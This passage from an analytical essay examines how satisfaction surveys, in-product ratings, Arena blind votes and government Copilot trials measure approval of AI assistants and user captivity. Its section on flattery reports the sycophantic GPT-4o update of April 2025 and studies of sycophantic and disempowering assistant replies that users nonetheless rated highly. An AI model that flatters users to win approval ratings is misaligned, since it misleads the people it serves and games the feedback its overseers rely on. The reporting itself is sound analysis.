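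Awan and colleagues asked people who paid for ChatGPT what they would do if the price rose by 25%. Of the 69 who answered, 43.5% said they would keep their plan, 21.7% would move to a cheaper one, 20.3% would switch to a rival and 14.5%, or ten people, would give up AI altogether. These answers may not match what people would actually do, and some of the ten may just have been annoyed by the idea of paying more. The 43.5% who would keep their plan may be captive, or they may think the product would still be worth the money.

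More American adults expect AI to affect them badly than well, according to Pew Research Center. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* found that trust in the industry had softened since October 2025 while use kept rising. This might happen if people felt compelled to use something they didn't trust, but people can also distrust an industry and still find its products handy for tasks like rewriting an email.

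How free somebody is to leave therefore depends a good deal on who they are and what they use AI for. The judgements in this table are rough, and one person can belong in several rows.

| Type of user | Changing to another assistant | Doing without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Casual user of a free assistant | Easy | Easy |
| Heavy user with a long history | Possible, with some work and some loss | Depends on what they use it for |
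| Microsoft 365 subscriber at home | Easy, but they may go on paying for Copilot | Easy, since they can ignore Copilot or switch it off |
| Person attached to one assistant | Possible but painful | Possible but painful |
| Employee with one permitted assistant | Impossible at work | Depends on the employer |
| Professional whose competitors use AI | Usually easy | Possibly very costly |

Few consumers seem captive to a single brand of assistant. Most have already tried a rival, and mainly habit and inconvenience keep them from switching, though stored history is likely to matter more as it accumulates. Captivity is a more serious possibility for employees, and for the probably small group of people who are emotionally attached to an assistant they no longer like.

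Category-level captivity may be more widespread, especially among people who use AI to earn a living, but there is less evidence for it. Surveys that count how many assistants people use can't detect it. For example, a translator who can't work without AI but tries a new assistant every month would look like one of the freest users in Zou's survey.

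## What do independent satisfaction surveys of AI assistants show?

Most consumers can change assistants fairly easily, so unhappy ones should tend to leave. YouGov's surveys in Britain and the United States can be used to check this because they include people who have stopped using an assistant as well as current users. The ACSI's scores come only from recent users, but they can be compared with scores for other industries.

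### The ACSI's first AI scores

In March 2026 the ACSI surveyed 2,711 American adults. The combined score of 73 comes from the 44% (about 1,200 people) who had recently used an AI platform. Gemini scored highest at 76, followed by Copilot (74), Claude and ChatGPT (73 each), and Grok and Perplexity (71 each). The ACSI plans to update these scores twice a year, but no second wave appears to have come out by early December 2026, so the scores don't yet show a trend.

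The differences between brands' scores are small, and some of the scores probably come from few respondents. The research group Epoch AI (2026) surveyed a randomly recruited panel and estimates that about 4% of American adults used Claude in a given week that spring. A similar share of the ACSI's sample would be roughly 110 people. If individual scores were typically 20 points from the average, the margin of error on Claude's score would be nearly 4 points either way, wide enough to include every other brand's score.

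AI's tie with energy utilities is no evidence that its users are captive, because industries can score similarly even when their customers have very different amounts of choice. Food delivery, whose customers can switch apps in a minute, scored 74. Internet service providers scored 72, though many American homes have only one or two to choose from.

The same score can also have different causes. Most people expect little from an electricity company beyond power and a correct bill, whereas AI users have heard for years that the product will transform their work. In the ACSI's view, high expectations hold AI's score down.

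The two scores also cover different kinds of customers. Nearly every household needs electricity, so the utilities' score of 73 includes people who would leave if they could. The AI score, also 73, leaves out the 56% of adults who hadn't recently used AI, many of whom would presumably be hard to please. If those adults had to use an assistant and rated it 60 on average, the AI score would drop to about 66.

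Selection may also help explain why Generation Z, the youngest adults in the survey, gave AI only 69 when every older generation gave it 74. ACSI's *As AI Use Grows, Americans Worry About Losing Human Interaction* (2026) attributes the gap to young people pushing AI furthest into creative and analytical work, where it is still uneven. Generation Z users do use it more ambitiously, with 39% writing longer pieces with it, compared with 8% of baby boomers, who mostly use it to look things up.

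But older users are also a more select group. The Pew Research Center found that about three-quarters of Americans aged 65 and over never use chatbots, compared with four in ten or fewer of those under 50. An older person who finds AI irritating can ignore it and never appear in a satisfaction survey, while an irritated student whose classmates all use it may carry on and give it a 5. In that case, captivity to AI assistants as a category would be lowering the score, though the ACSI didn't ask respondents whether they felt able to stop.

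### Why might subscribers be happier?

People who paid for an assistant, or had a paid version of it, gave higher scores than people on the basic version.

| Assistant | Premium users | Basic users | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 82 | 76 | 6 |
| ChatGPT | 80 | 73 | 7 |
| Copilot | 79 | 74 | 5 |
| Grok | 79 | 71 | 8 |
| Claude | 76 | 73 | 3 |
| Perplexity | 74 | 71 | 3 |

The ACSI concludes that paid features are keeping users and building brand loyalty. That may be right, since subscribers usually get stronger models and higher usage limits. But the survey compares different people, and those who already liked ChatGPT were the most likely to start paying for it.

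Cancellation also raises the premium group's average satisfaction, because disappointed subscribers go back to the free version, where they may lower the basic group's average. Monthly subscriptions are easy to cancel, so the survivor effect could be stronger among subscribers than among users as a whole, even though the people who cancelled still use the product.

Some subscribers may also convince themselves that the money was well spent. But paying can lower satisfaction too, because a person who pays $20 a month expects more than one who pays nothing. Neither effect is likely to matter much for Copilot, since employers and schools provide most of its paid plans. Copilot's premium users were still 5 points more satisfied than its basic users, so at least one of these gaps probably has little to do with justifying a personal expense.

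These results rest on few subscribers. Each brand's basic score is identical to its overall score, which can only happen if there were too few subscribers to move the average. Allowing for rounding, subscribers made up at most a seventh of the ChatGPT users surveyed. Even if half of the ACSI's 1,200 AI users rated ChatGPT, at most about 86 of them were subscribers.

### Current and former users

Sellers gives YouGov's net satisfaction scores in Britain for March to July 2026. *The AI model insurers keep signing deals with* (Sellers, 2026) gives the American scores for February to July. Three of the scores in the table follow from the gaps YouGov published between current and former users, and the last column is an estimate explained below.

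| Country and assistant | Current users | Former users | Both together | Estimated share still using it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain: ChatGPT | 66.6 | 2.9 | 46.0 | 68% |
| Britain: Claude | 74.5 | 21.8 | 56.2 | 65% |
| Britain: Perplexity | 70.5 | 18.7 | 43.7 | 48% |
| Britain: Grok | 57.7 | −4.7 | 24.6 | 47% |
| Britain: Apple Intelligence | 48.9 | 18.1 | 32.4 | 46% |
| Britain: DeepSeek | 77.2 | 14.7 | 35.1 | 33% |
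| US: ChatGPT | 72.5 | −2.8 | 53.5 | 75% |
| US: Gemini | 69.7 | 10.7 | 51.3 | 69% |
| US: Claude | 76.0 | 30.4 | 59.3 | 63% |
| US: Apple Intelligence | 75.1 | 33.5 | 57.7 | 58% |

A brand could get a high combined score just because few of its users have left. To check this, treat the combined score as a weighted average, where w is the share of people who still use the assistant:

combined score = w × current users' score + (1 − w) × former users' score

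Rearranging gives w:

w = (combined score − former users' score) ÷ (current users' score − former users' score)

In Britain, the share of current users is (46.0 − 2.9) ÷ (66.6 − 2.9), or about 68%, for ChatGPT and about 65% for Claude. Claude's lead therefore doesn't come from a larger share of current users. If its share had matched ChatGPT's, it would have scored 57.5 and led by slightly more.

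In the United States, ChatGPT's combined score is only 5.8 points below Claude's, partly because ChatGPT has kept a larger share of its users. About 75% of the people who have used ChatGPT still do, compared with 63% for Claude. With Claude's mix of current and former users, ChatGPT would have scored 44.9, more than 14 points below Claude.

DeepSeek's current users in Britain are the most satisfied of any assistant's, but it ranks only seventh overall because about two-thirds of the people who have tried it no longer use it. With ChatGPT's mix of current and former users, it would have scored 57.0, almost level with Claude.

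The American figures come from at least 220 current users and 280 former users of each brand. At those sizes, the margin of error would be around 7 points for a typical current-user score and up to about 10 for a former-user score. The 33-point difference between Claude's and ChatGPT's former users is far too big to be due to chance, but Claude's overall lead of 5.8 points could be.

### What the gap can tell us

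In Britain, ChatGPT's net score is 46.0 among everyone who has used it and 66.6 among those who still do. If nobody changed their opinion when they left, the survivor effect of those departures has raised the current users' score by about 20 points.

That matters when comparing an assistant people can leave with one they can't. If an employer blocks every assistant but one and its staff give that one a net score of 46, the score matches the one from everyone who has tried ChatGPT, happy or not, even though it looks much worse than ChatGPT's 66.6.

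The gap is also evidence against widespread brand-level captivity. Around a third of British people who have used ChatGPT seem to have stopped, and on average they like it far less than current users do. If unhappy users couldn't leave, there would be few former users, and the dissatisfaction would show up among current ones. Some remaining users could still be stuck, but most of the dissatisfied users have evidently left.

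The two scores come from different people, so the gap between them is a poor guide to how opinions of a product change once the novelty fades, although Sellers treats it as a rough one. If nine users loved a product for years and a tenth user found it annoying from the first day, the gap would be enormous even though nobody's opinion had changed. To measure how opinions change, YouGov would have to follow the same people over time.

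A low score among former users also doesn't show why they left. Some may have been content with ChatGPT and thought it second-rate only after trying Claude. Others may have judged it more harshly after leaving, to feel better about the decision. People who left in 2023 may be rating a version that no longer exists, which is a bigger problem for ChatGPT than for newer assistants.

ChatGPT's near-zero score of 2.9 in Britain could mean that former users were split almost evenly between satisfied and dissatisfied, or that most had no strong view and had simply stopped needing it.

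Small gaps are just as ambiguous. In Britain, Apple Intelligence has a gap of only 30.8 points, Sellers notes, and its current users are not very happy. In the United States, its current users gave it 75.1, only a point behind Claude. Unhappy British users may be staying because the assistant is built into Apple's devices and leaving would mean buying another phone. But that wouldn't explain the difference between the countries, since it is just as hard to separate from the phone in both. Either the two countries differ for some other reason or at least one of the samples is unreliable.

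### Disagreement between surveys

The ACSI and YouGov surveyed Americans at about the same time and got different rankings. Copilot came second of six in the ACSI's survey and eighth of ten in YouGov's. Claude tied with ChatGPT in the ACSI's survey and beat it in YouGov's. Gemini led the ACSI's survey but ranked behind both ChatGPT and Claude in YouGov's.

Former users can't account for all of this, since even without them Gemini trails the other two in YouGov's figures. The questions probably matter more. A user who moves from 7 to 9 out of 10 raises the ACSI's score, whereas YouGov's net score counts a mildly satisfied user the same as a delighted one. An assistant with many delighted users and a fair number of unhappy ones would therefore do better with the ACSI, and one that nearly everybody finds decent would do better with YouGov.

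ChatGPT and Claude were practically tied among the enthusiasts Awan and colleagues surveyed. The ACSI and YouGov clearly agree only that Grok ranks at or near the bottom. The ranking of the leading assistants doesn't deserve much weight because it depends too much on who runs the survey and how.

### The happiest users don't use the favourite

Claude has the most satisfied users in Britain, yet few people name it as their favourite. YouGov found that 30.0% of British AI users liked or preferred using ChatGPT most, followed by Alexa (12.7%), Copilot (11.6%), Gemini (11.3%) and Claude (4.3%). Claude was also fifth in the United States, with 6.1% to ChatGPT's 33.7%.

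Much of the difference between satisfaction and preference rankings comes from how the two are calculated. Satisfaction is averaged over people who have tried a product, so a brand with few users can rank first. Preference is a share of all AI users, including those who have never heard of the brand. Only 36.6% of British AI users knew of Claude. Dividing each brand's preference by its awareness gives 11.7% for Claude and 32.4% for ChatGPT, which reduces ChatGPT's lead over Claude from about seven to one to under three to one.

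The same adjustment applies to accuracy. YouGov asked American AI users whether each tool gave accurate information, and Claude's net score rose from 14.4 among all respondents to 24.3 among those who knew the brand. ChatGPT's rose only from 30.3 to about 32, because nearly everyone knows it. Fame explains part of ChatGPT's lead, but people who know both brands still seem to rate ChatGPT higher.

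People can know a product's name without having used it. Which? found that 46% of British ChatGPT users said its fame was one reason they took it up, while 37% said they were just curious. People who sought out a less familiar assistant may have had a particular use in mind and been more likely to find that it suited them. This fits YouGov's finding that 7.5% of knowledge workers in Britain, such as programmers and lawyers, prefer Claude, compared with 2.1% of frontline workers, such as drivers and cooks.

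If so, becoming as widely used as ChatGPT might lower Claude's score, since the newcomers would include more people it didn't suit. There is a little evidence against this. Which? found that similar shares of each tool's users chose it for the quality of its search results, so users of less famous assistants may be no choosier than anyone else.

Preferring an assistant is closer to endorsing it than being satisfied with it is, because preference involves choosing one product over others. Someone whose employer permits only one assistant could call it satisfactory and still say they preferred a rival. But YouGov asks people to choose only among tools they would consider using, and many consider only the ones they know. It also doesn't offer the answer "none of these, if I had the choice" for people who would rather do without AI.

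### Contented users and a wary public

The general public is more negative about AI than one might expect from these scores. In February 2026, 40% of American adults told Pew Research Center that AI would have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, and far fewer expected a positive one. 31% expected a negative effect on themselves, and about a quarter expected a positive one. About two-thirds thought AI was advancing too quickly, and 2% too slowly.

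British surveys show similar results. In King's College London's *AI and the future of work* (2026), 48% of people said they would rather avoid AI-based technologies, and only 24% thought AI was positive for humanity. Britain's Office for National Statistics (2026) found that 41% of adults didn't think AI could have a positive impact on their lives. But Morning Consult found that distrust was concentrated almost entirely in rich English-speaking countries, which is where the ACSI and YouGov collected their scores.

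Both results can be true partly because they come from different people. About half of American adults don't use chatbots, and six in ten of these non-users give lack of interest as a major reason. If 40% of users expected AI to affect them well and 20% badly, while 10% of non-users expected a good effect and 42% a bad one, a population split equally between the two groups would be 25% positive and 31% negative. That is almost exactly Pew's result, even though users in this example are positive by two to one.

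Those four percentages are invented, and Pew's findings on age suggest that real people don't divide neatly into happy users and hostile non-users. Adults under 30 are among the heaviest users of chatbots, yet they are more likely than older people to expect AI to harm both society and themselves.

People are also answering different questions when they rate an assistant and when they report their worries about AI. In the same Pew survey, 30% of all adults said chatbots helped their productivity and only 5% said chatbots hurt it. Since half of adults don't use chatbots, roughly six in ten users notice a benefit. A copywriter may be delighted that an assistant finishes a draft in ten minutes and frightened for the same reason. When the ACSI asked about worries, 43% of people chose less contact between humans and 31% chose losing their own job. A user could fear both and still rate Gemini 9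 out of 10, because neither is a fault in the product.

Category-level captivity would produce the same combination, as with the translator who likes her assistant but would rather nobody in her trade used one. The surveys make this plausible but can't show how common it is. In a King's College London survey, for example, 43% of people expected to use AI in future, while 48% would rather avoid it. These figures add up to only 91%, so it's possible that nobody belongs to both groups.

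A second British survey asked more directly about avoiding AI. According to King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026), 70% thought it would be difficult or impossible to avoid being exposed to AI even if they wanted to. Exposure includes seeing an AI summary at the top of a web search or a chatbot on a bank's website, so the figure doesn't mean that 70% of people feel unable to stop using ChatGPT. In the same survey, 42% said they deliberately limited how much AI they used, which suggests that many people feel they have some control.

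Other polling implies that some people use AI while disliking the companies behind it. YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* reports that half of Britons use AI every week, and Hale (2026), in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*, reports that three in five aren't fans of the AI giants. If both figures cover the whole adult population, at least one adult in ten uses AI weekly without being a fan of the firms that make it. They may feel they have no choice, or they may just think better of the product than of its maker. In YouGov's *As OpenAI reportedly prepares an IPO*, Britons who knew of ChatGPT rated it above the average AI brand in almost every respect, despite the controversies surrounding OpenAI.

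## What do the ratings and comparisons collected inside AI products measure?

In surveys, people sum up weeks or months of using an assistant. AI companies also record users' immediate reactions, such as a click on a thumbs-up button or a choice between two versions of an answer. They use these reactions to train models and to decide which models to release. How much a rating can show about approval depends on what the user is comparing and whether they can reject every option.

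### Thumbs, choices, blind votes and retention

The simplest signal is the pair of thumbs buttons in ChatGPT or Claude. Companies can summarise the clicks as a positivity rate, the percentage of ratings that are thumbs-up. If users give three of 100 answers a thumbs-up, one a thumbs-down and the rest no rating, the positivity rate is 75%. Users who click may differ from those who don't (non-response bias), and people's reasons for clicking can change. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of Claude conversations by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, points out that as models make fewer basic mistakes, users have fewer to complain about. Other kinds of conversation then make up more of the ratings, even if users' opinions of those conversations stay the same.

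An assistant may also show two answers to the same request and ask which is better. The user can see what they are comparing, but both answers usually come from the same company, so a ChatGPT user who would have preferred Claude's answer can't choose it.

Arena, a public website that began as Chatbot Arena in 2023, lets visitors compare models from many companies. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes. The names appear only afterwards, so a brand's reputation can't affect the vote. Arena's *FAQ* says votes cast with the names showing don't count towards the ranking. Anyone can take part, but in one large set of Arena votes, the most active 1% of voters cast 22% of the votes.

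Retention is the share of users who still use a product after a set time. It includes people who never click a rating button. But it only records dissatisfaction when a user leaves, so the captive office worker counts as retained however bad the permitted assistant gets. Retention is also easy to confuse with growth. If 40 of an assistant's 100 users leave and 60 new people join, its user count rises by 20%, but its retention is only 60%.

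| Signal | Who answers | What they compare | Can they reject everything? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | Users who choose to click | An answer or conversation with what they hoped for | They can reject the answer, but not name something better |
| Choice between two answers | Users whom the company asks | Two answers, usually from one company | Only if the company offers "neither" |
| Arena vote | Visitors to a public website | Two answers from unnamed models | Yes, by voting "both are bad" |
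| Retention | Every user, without being asked | Staying with leaving | Only if they are free to leave |

### What a preference leaves out

Arena turns its votes into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons. Each AI model gets a score, and the probability that people prefer A to B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

probability of preferring A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(A's score − B's score))

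The constant e is about 2.718. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the difference is 1 and the probability is 1 ÷ (1 + 0.37), or 73%. The probability is also 73% if A scores −3 and B scores −4, because the difference is still 1.

Suppose a positive score means that people are glad to have an answer and a negative one means that they would rather have had none. If two models score 2 and 1, people are choosing the better of two good answers, and if they score −3 and −4, people are choosing the less bad of two poor ones. The votes look the same in both cases, and collecting more of them doesn't help, because adding 5 to every score leaves the predictions unchanged. The method can rank the models, but it can't show which of them, if any, people approve of.

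Satisfaction scores, in Rusbult's formulas, don't account for a user's alternatives, whereas a choice between two answers leaves out the user's expectations.

The Bradley-Terry model is also only an approximation. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) tests its assumption that one score per model is enough, and finds that the assumption fails for similar models. Votes between near-copies are more decisive than one would expect for answers that are hard to tell apart. A better formula might measure the gaps between models more accurately, but we would still need other evidence to know whether people approved of either one.

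### Letting people reject both answers

A third choice, "neither", can provide that evidence. We can give it a score of 0 and extend the formula so that each choice's share of the votes is proportional to e raised to the power of its score. The two pairs from the example then have very different vote shares.

| | Scores of 2 and 1 | Scores of −3 and −4 |
|---|---|---|
| Choose A | 66.5% | 4.7% |
| Choose B | 24.5% | 1.7% |
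| Choose neither | 9.0% | 93.6% |
| A's share of the votes for A or B | 73% | 73% |

A company that published only the bottom row could describe A as the clear favourite in both cases.

Arena added a "both are bad" button in April 2023, alongside the buttons for answer A, answer B and a tie. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed nearly 1.8 million votes cast from May 2023 to August 2024. Voters rejected both answers in 17.0% of these votes and called a tie in 18.7%.

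To find out whether people's standards had risen, the researchers focused on 1.26 million votes between models whose versions never changed. For the same pair of models, the share of votes for "both are bad" rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Fourteen pairs were compared often in both 2023 and 2024, and the share rose in all fourteen, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. But voters who picked a winner in 2024 chose the stronger model about as often at the end of the period as at the start. A survey without the "both are bad" option would therefore have missed the fall in approval.

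Neither harder questions nor a change in who was voting can fully explain the rise. It also appeared on easy English requests, at 1.30 points a month. Among voters seen over at least a month, the share rose by 1.90 points a month when Chen and colleagues compared each voter with their own earlier votes. They identified voters by network address, so some may have been several people sharing a connection. People who arrived later were also harsher from their first recorded vote. They had presumably used better AI elsewhere and come to expect more, which Thibaut and Kelley would call a higher comparison level. They may also have become better at spotting mistakes.

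The models on the site improved so much that an average one from August 2024 would be expected to beat an average one from May 2023 about 78% of the time. Yet voters rejected both answers in 20.6% of comparisons at the end of the period, compared with 19.4% at the start. A company could therefore truthfully say that people preferred each new model to the last, even while people kept rejecting answers as often as before.

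Arena's ranking has not always used this information. *Human level representation?*, a discussion that the user ehalit started on the AI model-sharing website Hugging Face, includes ranking code that gave each model half a point for a "both are bad" vote, the same as for a tie. Two excellent answers therefore had the same effect on the ranking as two useless ones. Someone in the discussion suggested counting a "both are bad" vote as a win for human intelligence over both models.

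In *Add "both bad" option*, ChuckMcSneed asked for a "both bad" button on Judge Arena, where people compare AI models that grade other models' answers. A staff member at Atla, the company behind the site, objected that A, B and tie already cover every possible result, and that "both bad" would invite "both good", "both mediocre" and so on. The objection is reasonable if the aim is to rank the models. But another user had often seen both AI judges give 4 or 5 out of 5 to something the user thought deserved a 2, and had no way to report it without the button.

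The wording of the option also matters. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a collection of human judgements for training AI models, lets annotators mark "neither response is valid", but only for egregious problems. If both answers follow the instructions but could be better, the annotator has to pick one. Arena's voters have no such rule and can reject two answers just for being dull, so the two projects' rejection rates aren't comparable.

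Arena's "both are bad" button lets voters reject the two answers they are shown, but not AI assistants altogether. A person who clicks it may still need a third answer. The translator who can't keep her clients without AI could click it every time she votes, or never, and her votes would not show whether she would rather do without assistants.

### What companies publish

xAI tested early versions of its Grok 4.1 model on its own users for two weeks before releasing it in November 2025. xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025) reports that the new model "is preferred 64.78% of the time" over the previous one in blind comparisons. The report doesn't say how many comparisons xAI ran, how it counted ties or whether anyone could reject both answers. It also doesn't say whether the judges were users, though its phrase "live traffic" suggests that at least the requests came from them.

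The figure is probably not precise to two decimal places. With 10,000 comparisons, the margin of error would be almost one percentage point either way. xAI would have needed roughly 350 million comparisons to be sure of the second decimal place.

The same post calls Grok's 31-point lead over the best model from any other company on Arena a "commanding margin." Arena's scores use the scale of chess ratings, on which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. A 31-point lead means that, of every 100 voters who pick a winner, about 54 would choose Grok and 46 would choose the rival.

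OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), a release post from August, gives no figure for preference or satisfaction. It reports that a billion people use ChatGPT every week and that, on an internal test of financial, medical and legal questions, answers with at least one factual error were 68% less common with the new model than with an earlier one. Accuracy is arguably more useful to know than popularity, but this figure is incomplete in a similar way to a preference share, because OpenAI doesn't give the starting rate. A 68% reduction could be a drop from 50% to 16% or from 5% to 1.6%.

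OpenAI said in 2025 that before releasing an update to ChatGPT, it tries the new version on a small number of users and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between pairs of answers, and how they use the product. Outsiders see these results only when a company chooses to publish them, and companies have little reason to publish bad ones.

### The dispute over Arena's rankings

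Selective publication is also the main complaint in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a study by Singh and colleagues of Arena, where AI companies can test unreleased models under codenames. The study found that a handful of companies had privately tested many variants, 27 in one case, and published only the scores they liked. Singh and colleagues report that Arena appears to remove private tests from the data it releases, so they sampled comparisons from the site and recorded which models were involved.

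Testing many variants can raise a score by luck alone. Suppose a company enters 27 identical models, and each one's score is typically off by about 10 points because of random variation in the votes. The highest score will then be about 20 points above the models' true level. If the company publishes only that score, it has an advantage over a rival that entered one model.

Arena replied that the boost is far smaller than its critics claimed, about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that it expects the boost to disappear as new visitors vote on the released model. (An 11-point boost would raise a model's win rate against an equal opponent from 50% to 51.6%.) The critics' figure of 100 points or more came from a simulation in which they chose the amount of variation. Arena also denied having a secret policy. It said that its rules on private testing had been public since March 2024,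 that any company could test as many variants as the site had room for, and that large companies test more because they build more models.

The two sides also disagreed about whether training on Arena's data helps a model win there. The critics reported a 112% gain, but Arena pointed out that the experiment used a fixed set of 500 questions and an AI judge, with no human votes. Arena did agree to some changes. For example, if a company tests more than ten models at once, Arena will mark the winning model's score as provisional until the model has received 2,000 votes after its release.

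Arena's answer on luck is convincing if it collects enough new votes. But new votes can't correct for a company deliberately releasing the variant that voters like best. Arena regards that as a benefit, since a good test should help companies find their best model. It is a benefit only if the answers people like in a brief comparison are also the ones that serve them well.

Arena also has a financial interest in the companies it ranks, because it sells them evaluations. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this business had reached an annual rate of $100 million by June. The financial interest doesn't show that the rankings are biased, but it makes independent checks more valuable.

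### Flattery

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. Companies train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a scoring system rates them and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the scoring. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

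OpenAI didn't catch the problem in its tests before release. Some of its expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but the company went ahead because the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. It finished releasing the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it on the 28th.

Part of the problem was that OpenAI used similar ratings to train the model and to check it. If training teaches a model to earn thumbs-ups, a high rate of thumbs-ups afterwards is weak evidence that the model has become more helpful. OpenAI said in its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give far more weight to long-term satisfaction. But user feedback also helped expose the mistake, as one of the signals OpenAI monitored in the two days after the release.

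Cheng and colleagues tested the effect of flattery directly in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025). Participants considered conflicts with other people and got advice from either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic AI model. In both experiments that compared ratings, people who got the sycophantic advice rated it as better, trusted the model more and said they were more likely to use it again. They were also less willing to repair the conflict.

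This may be because the sycophantic model was less likely to mention the other person or their point of view. If you complain to an assistant about a friend who missed your birthday, it can agree that you deserve better or ask what was going on in the friend's life that week. The first answer is probably nicer to read. Some people in a conflict are right and have nothing to repair, so a drop in willingness to make up isn't always harmful. The participants also reported only what they intended to do, and people don't always follow through.

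Sharma and colleagues looked for something similar in real conversations with Claude. They said a conversation had "disempowerment potential" if it might leave a person with false beliefs, or with judgements or actions that didn't fit their own values. Examples include an assistant confirming someone's belief that their family is spying on them, or writing every message a user sends to a partner. Severe forms were rare. The most common, which concerned false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025.

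Sharma and colleagues used an AI model to classify more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down over about a year. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, whether the risk was to the user's beliefs, values or actions.

The pattern changed when there were signs that the harm had happened. The positivity rate was still above average when users appeared to have adopted a false belief, presumably because they didn't know it was false, but it was well below average when they had acted against their own values. Some of those users had sent a message that Claude wrote and immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Ratings can therefore record harm that a user notices before rating the conversation, but someone who regrets a message a week later may never change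 the rating.

These results don't show that people prefer harmful answers, because the ratings apply to whole conversations and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. Someone in distress might give a thumbs-up because the assistant was kind, in a conversation where it also agreed with things it should have questioned. Sharma and colleagues also note that people may simply want to hand over some decisions.

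Flattery differs from captivity, because a person who enjoys being told they are right may be free to leave and may still prefer the flattering assistant to every rival. But flattery could lead to captivity if people come to rely on an assistant's approval and find it painful to give up. Sharma and colleagues found some users who asked Claude for guidance before almost every action and worried about reaching their message limit. A thumbs-up from one of these users could reflect gratitude, dependence or both.

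### What the ratings are good for

In-product ratings have advantages over surveys. Users can rate an answer within seconds of reading it, instead of trying to remember months later what an assistant was like. When a rating applies to a single answer, the company can read that answer and find any mistake. OpenAI still considers thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

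They are also numerous. Arena's voters cast over a million votes between unchanging models in 16 months, whereas only about 1,200 people contributed to the ACSI's AI score. Arena had enough votes to detect a change in voters' standards of less than two points a month. Having many voters doesn't make them representative, but Chiang and colleagues, who described Arena's method in *Chatbot Arena* (2024), showed that its votes agree with the judgement of experts.

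Blind comparisons also avoid some of the effects of captivity. Users may resent an assistant imposed on them, or grow to like it because they have no other, but neither feeling can easily affect a choice between two unnamed answers. On Arena, the office worker might even find that they prefer a model their employer has blocked.

Companies can get a similar benefit by randomly dividing their users between two versions of an assistant. Each version then gets roughly the same share of captive users, so captivity alone shouldn't make one version's ratings higher than the other's. If 70% of ratings are thumbs-up for the old version and 75% for the new one, the 5-point improvement is probably due to the product. The 70% is harder to interpret, because some of those ratings may come from people who would have left if they could.

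## How do people rate AI assistants chosen for them by an employer or a service?

How often staff use compulsory software doesn't show whether they like it, because a bank clerk who has to enter every loan into one system will use it all day, however bad it is. Much of the earlier research on workplace software avoided this problem by studying people who could refuse, and found that they intend to use a program if they think it is useful and easy to use. In *Do I really have to?*, Brown, Massey and colleagues (2002) expected those relationships to differ where an employer requires the software, and tested this in a field study at a bank. A clerk may intend to use the system mainly to keep their job. Any dissatisfaction then has to show in other ways, such as complaints or a private spreadsheet that does the same work.

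Many office workers now have an AI assistant that their employer picked. Zou found that employers and schools provide most of Copilot's paid plans. The British and Australian governments have published evaluations of Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version built into Word, Outlook and Teams. The civil servants in these trials didn't choose the brand, but many had volunteered and all could leave the assistant unused, so they were much freer than the bank clerk.

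### Four government evaluations

The largest trial gave 20,000 staff in 12 British government organisations a Microsoft 365 Copilot licence for the last three months of 2024. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) presents the combined results. Two of the 12 organisations also published their own results. The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) covers 1,000 licences, about 30% of which went to staff picked at random. The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) covers 3,549 licences. The Australian Treasury's *Evaluation of a trial of generative artificial intelligence (Copilot)* (2025) followed 218 volunteers for 14 weeks in mid-2024.

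| Evaluation | Who got a licence | Replies | Opinion of Copilot | Wish to keep it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government Digital Service | Staff in 12 organisations, chosen by unstated methods | 7,115 (about 36% of licences) | Average satisfaction of 7.7 out of 10 | 82% wouldn't want to go back to working without it |
| Department for Business and Trade | About 70% volunteers, 30% picked at random | 300 (32%) | 72% satisfied, under 1% dissatisfied, 19% no answer | Users were generally disappointed to lose it |
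| DWP | Volunteers and colleagues' nominees | 1,716 (48%) | 95% very or somewhat satisfied | 77% "extremely interested" in an extension |
| Australian Treasury | Volunteers | 59% or 71% in the final survey (the Treasury gives both) | Negative views rose from 0% to 21% | Staff kept their licences unless they declined |

The three British results aren't independent, because both departments took part in the larger experiment. In all three, most people who answered liked Copilot. The Department for Business and Trade also calculated a Net Promoter Score of 31 by subtracting the 18% of users who gave 6 or less from the 49% who gave 9 or 10.

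### Who answered

Only 2% of respondents to the cross-government survey had never used Copilot, but Microsoft's usage records show that about 20% of licence holders hadn't used it in the previous 30 days. The two figures measure slightly different things, since a person can try an assistant once and drop it, but people with little use for Copilot were probably also less likely to answer the survey. The Australian Treasury's evaluators suspected the same of their own survey. Their trial's coordinators had noticed that people who had a bad experience stopped engaging with messages about the trial, which may have included the survey invitations.

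Missing replies could make a large difference to a score. Of the DWP staff who replied, 95% were satisfied, but slightly more than half of the licence holders didn't reply. If 60% of those people were satisfied, the true figure for the whole trial would be about 77%, which is still good but much less striking.

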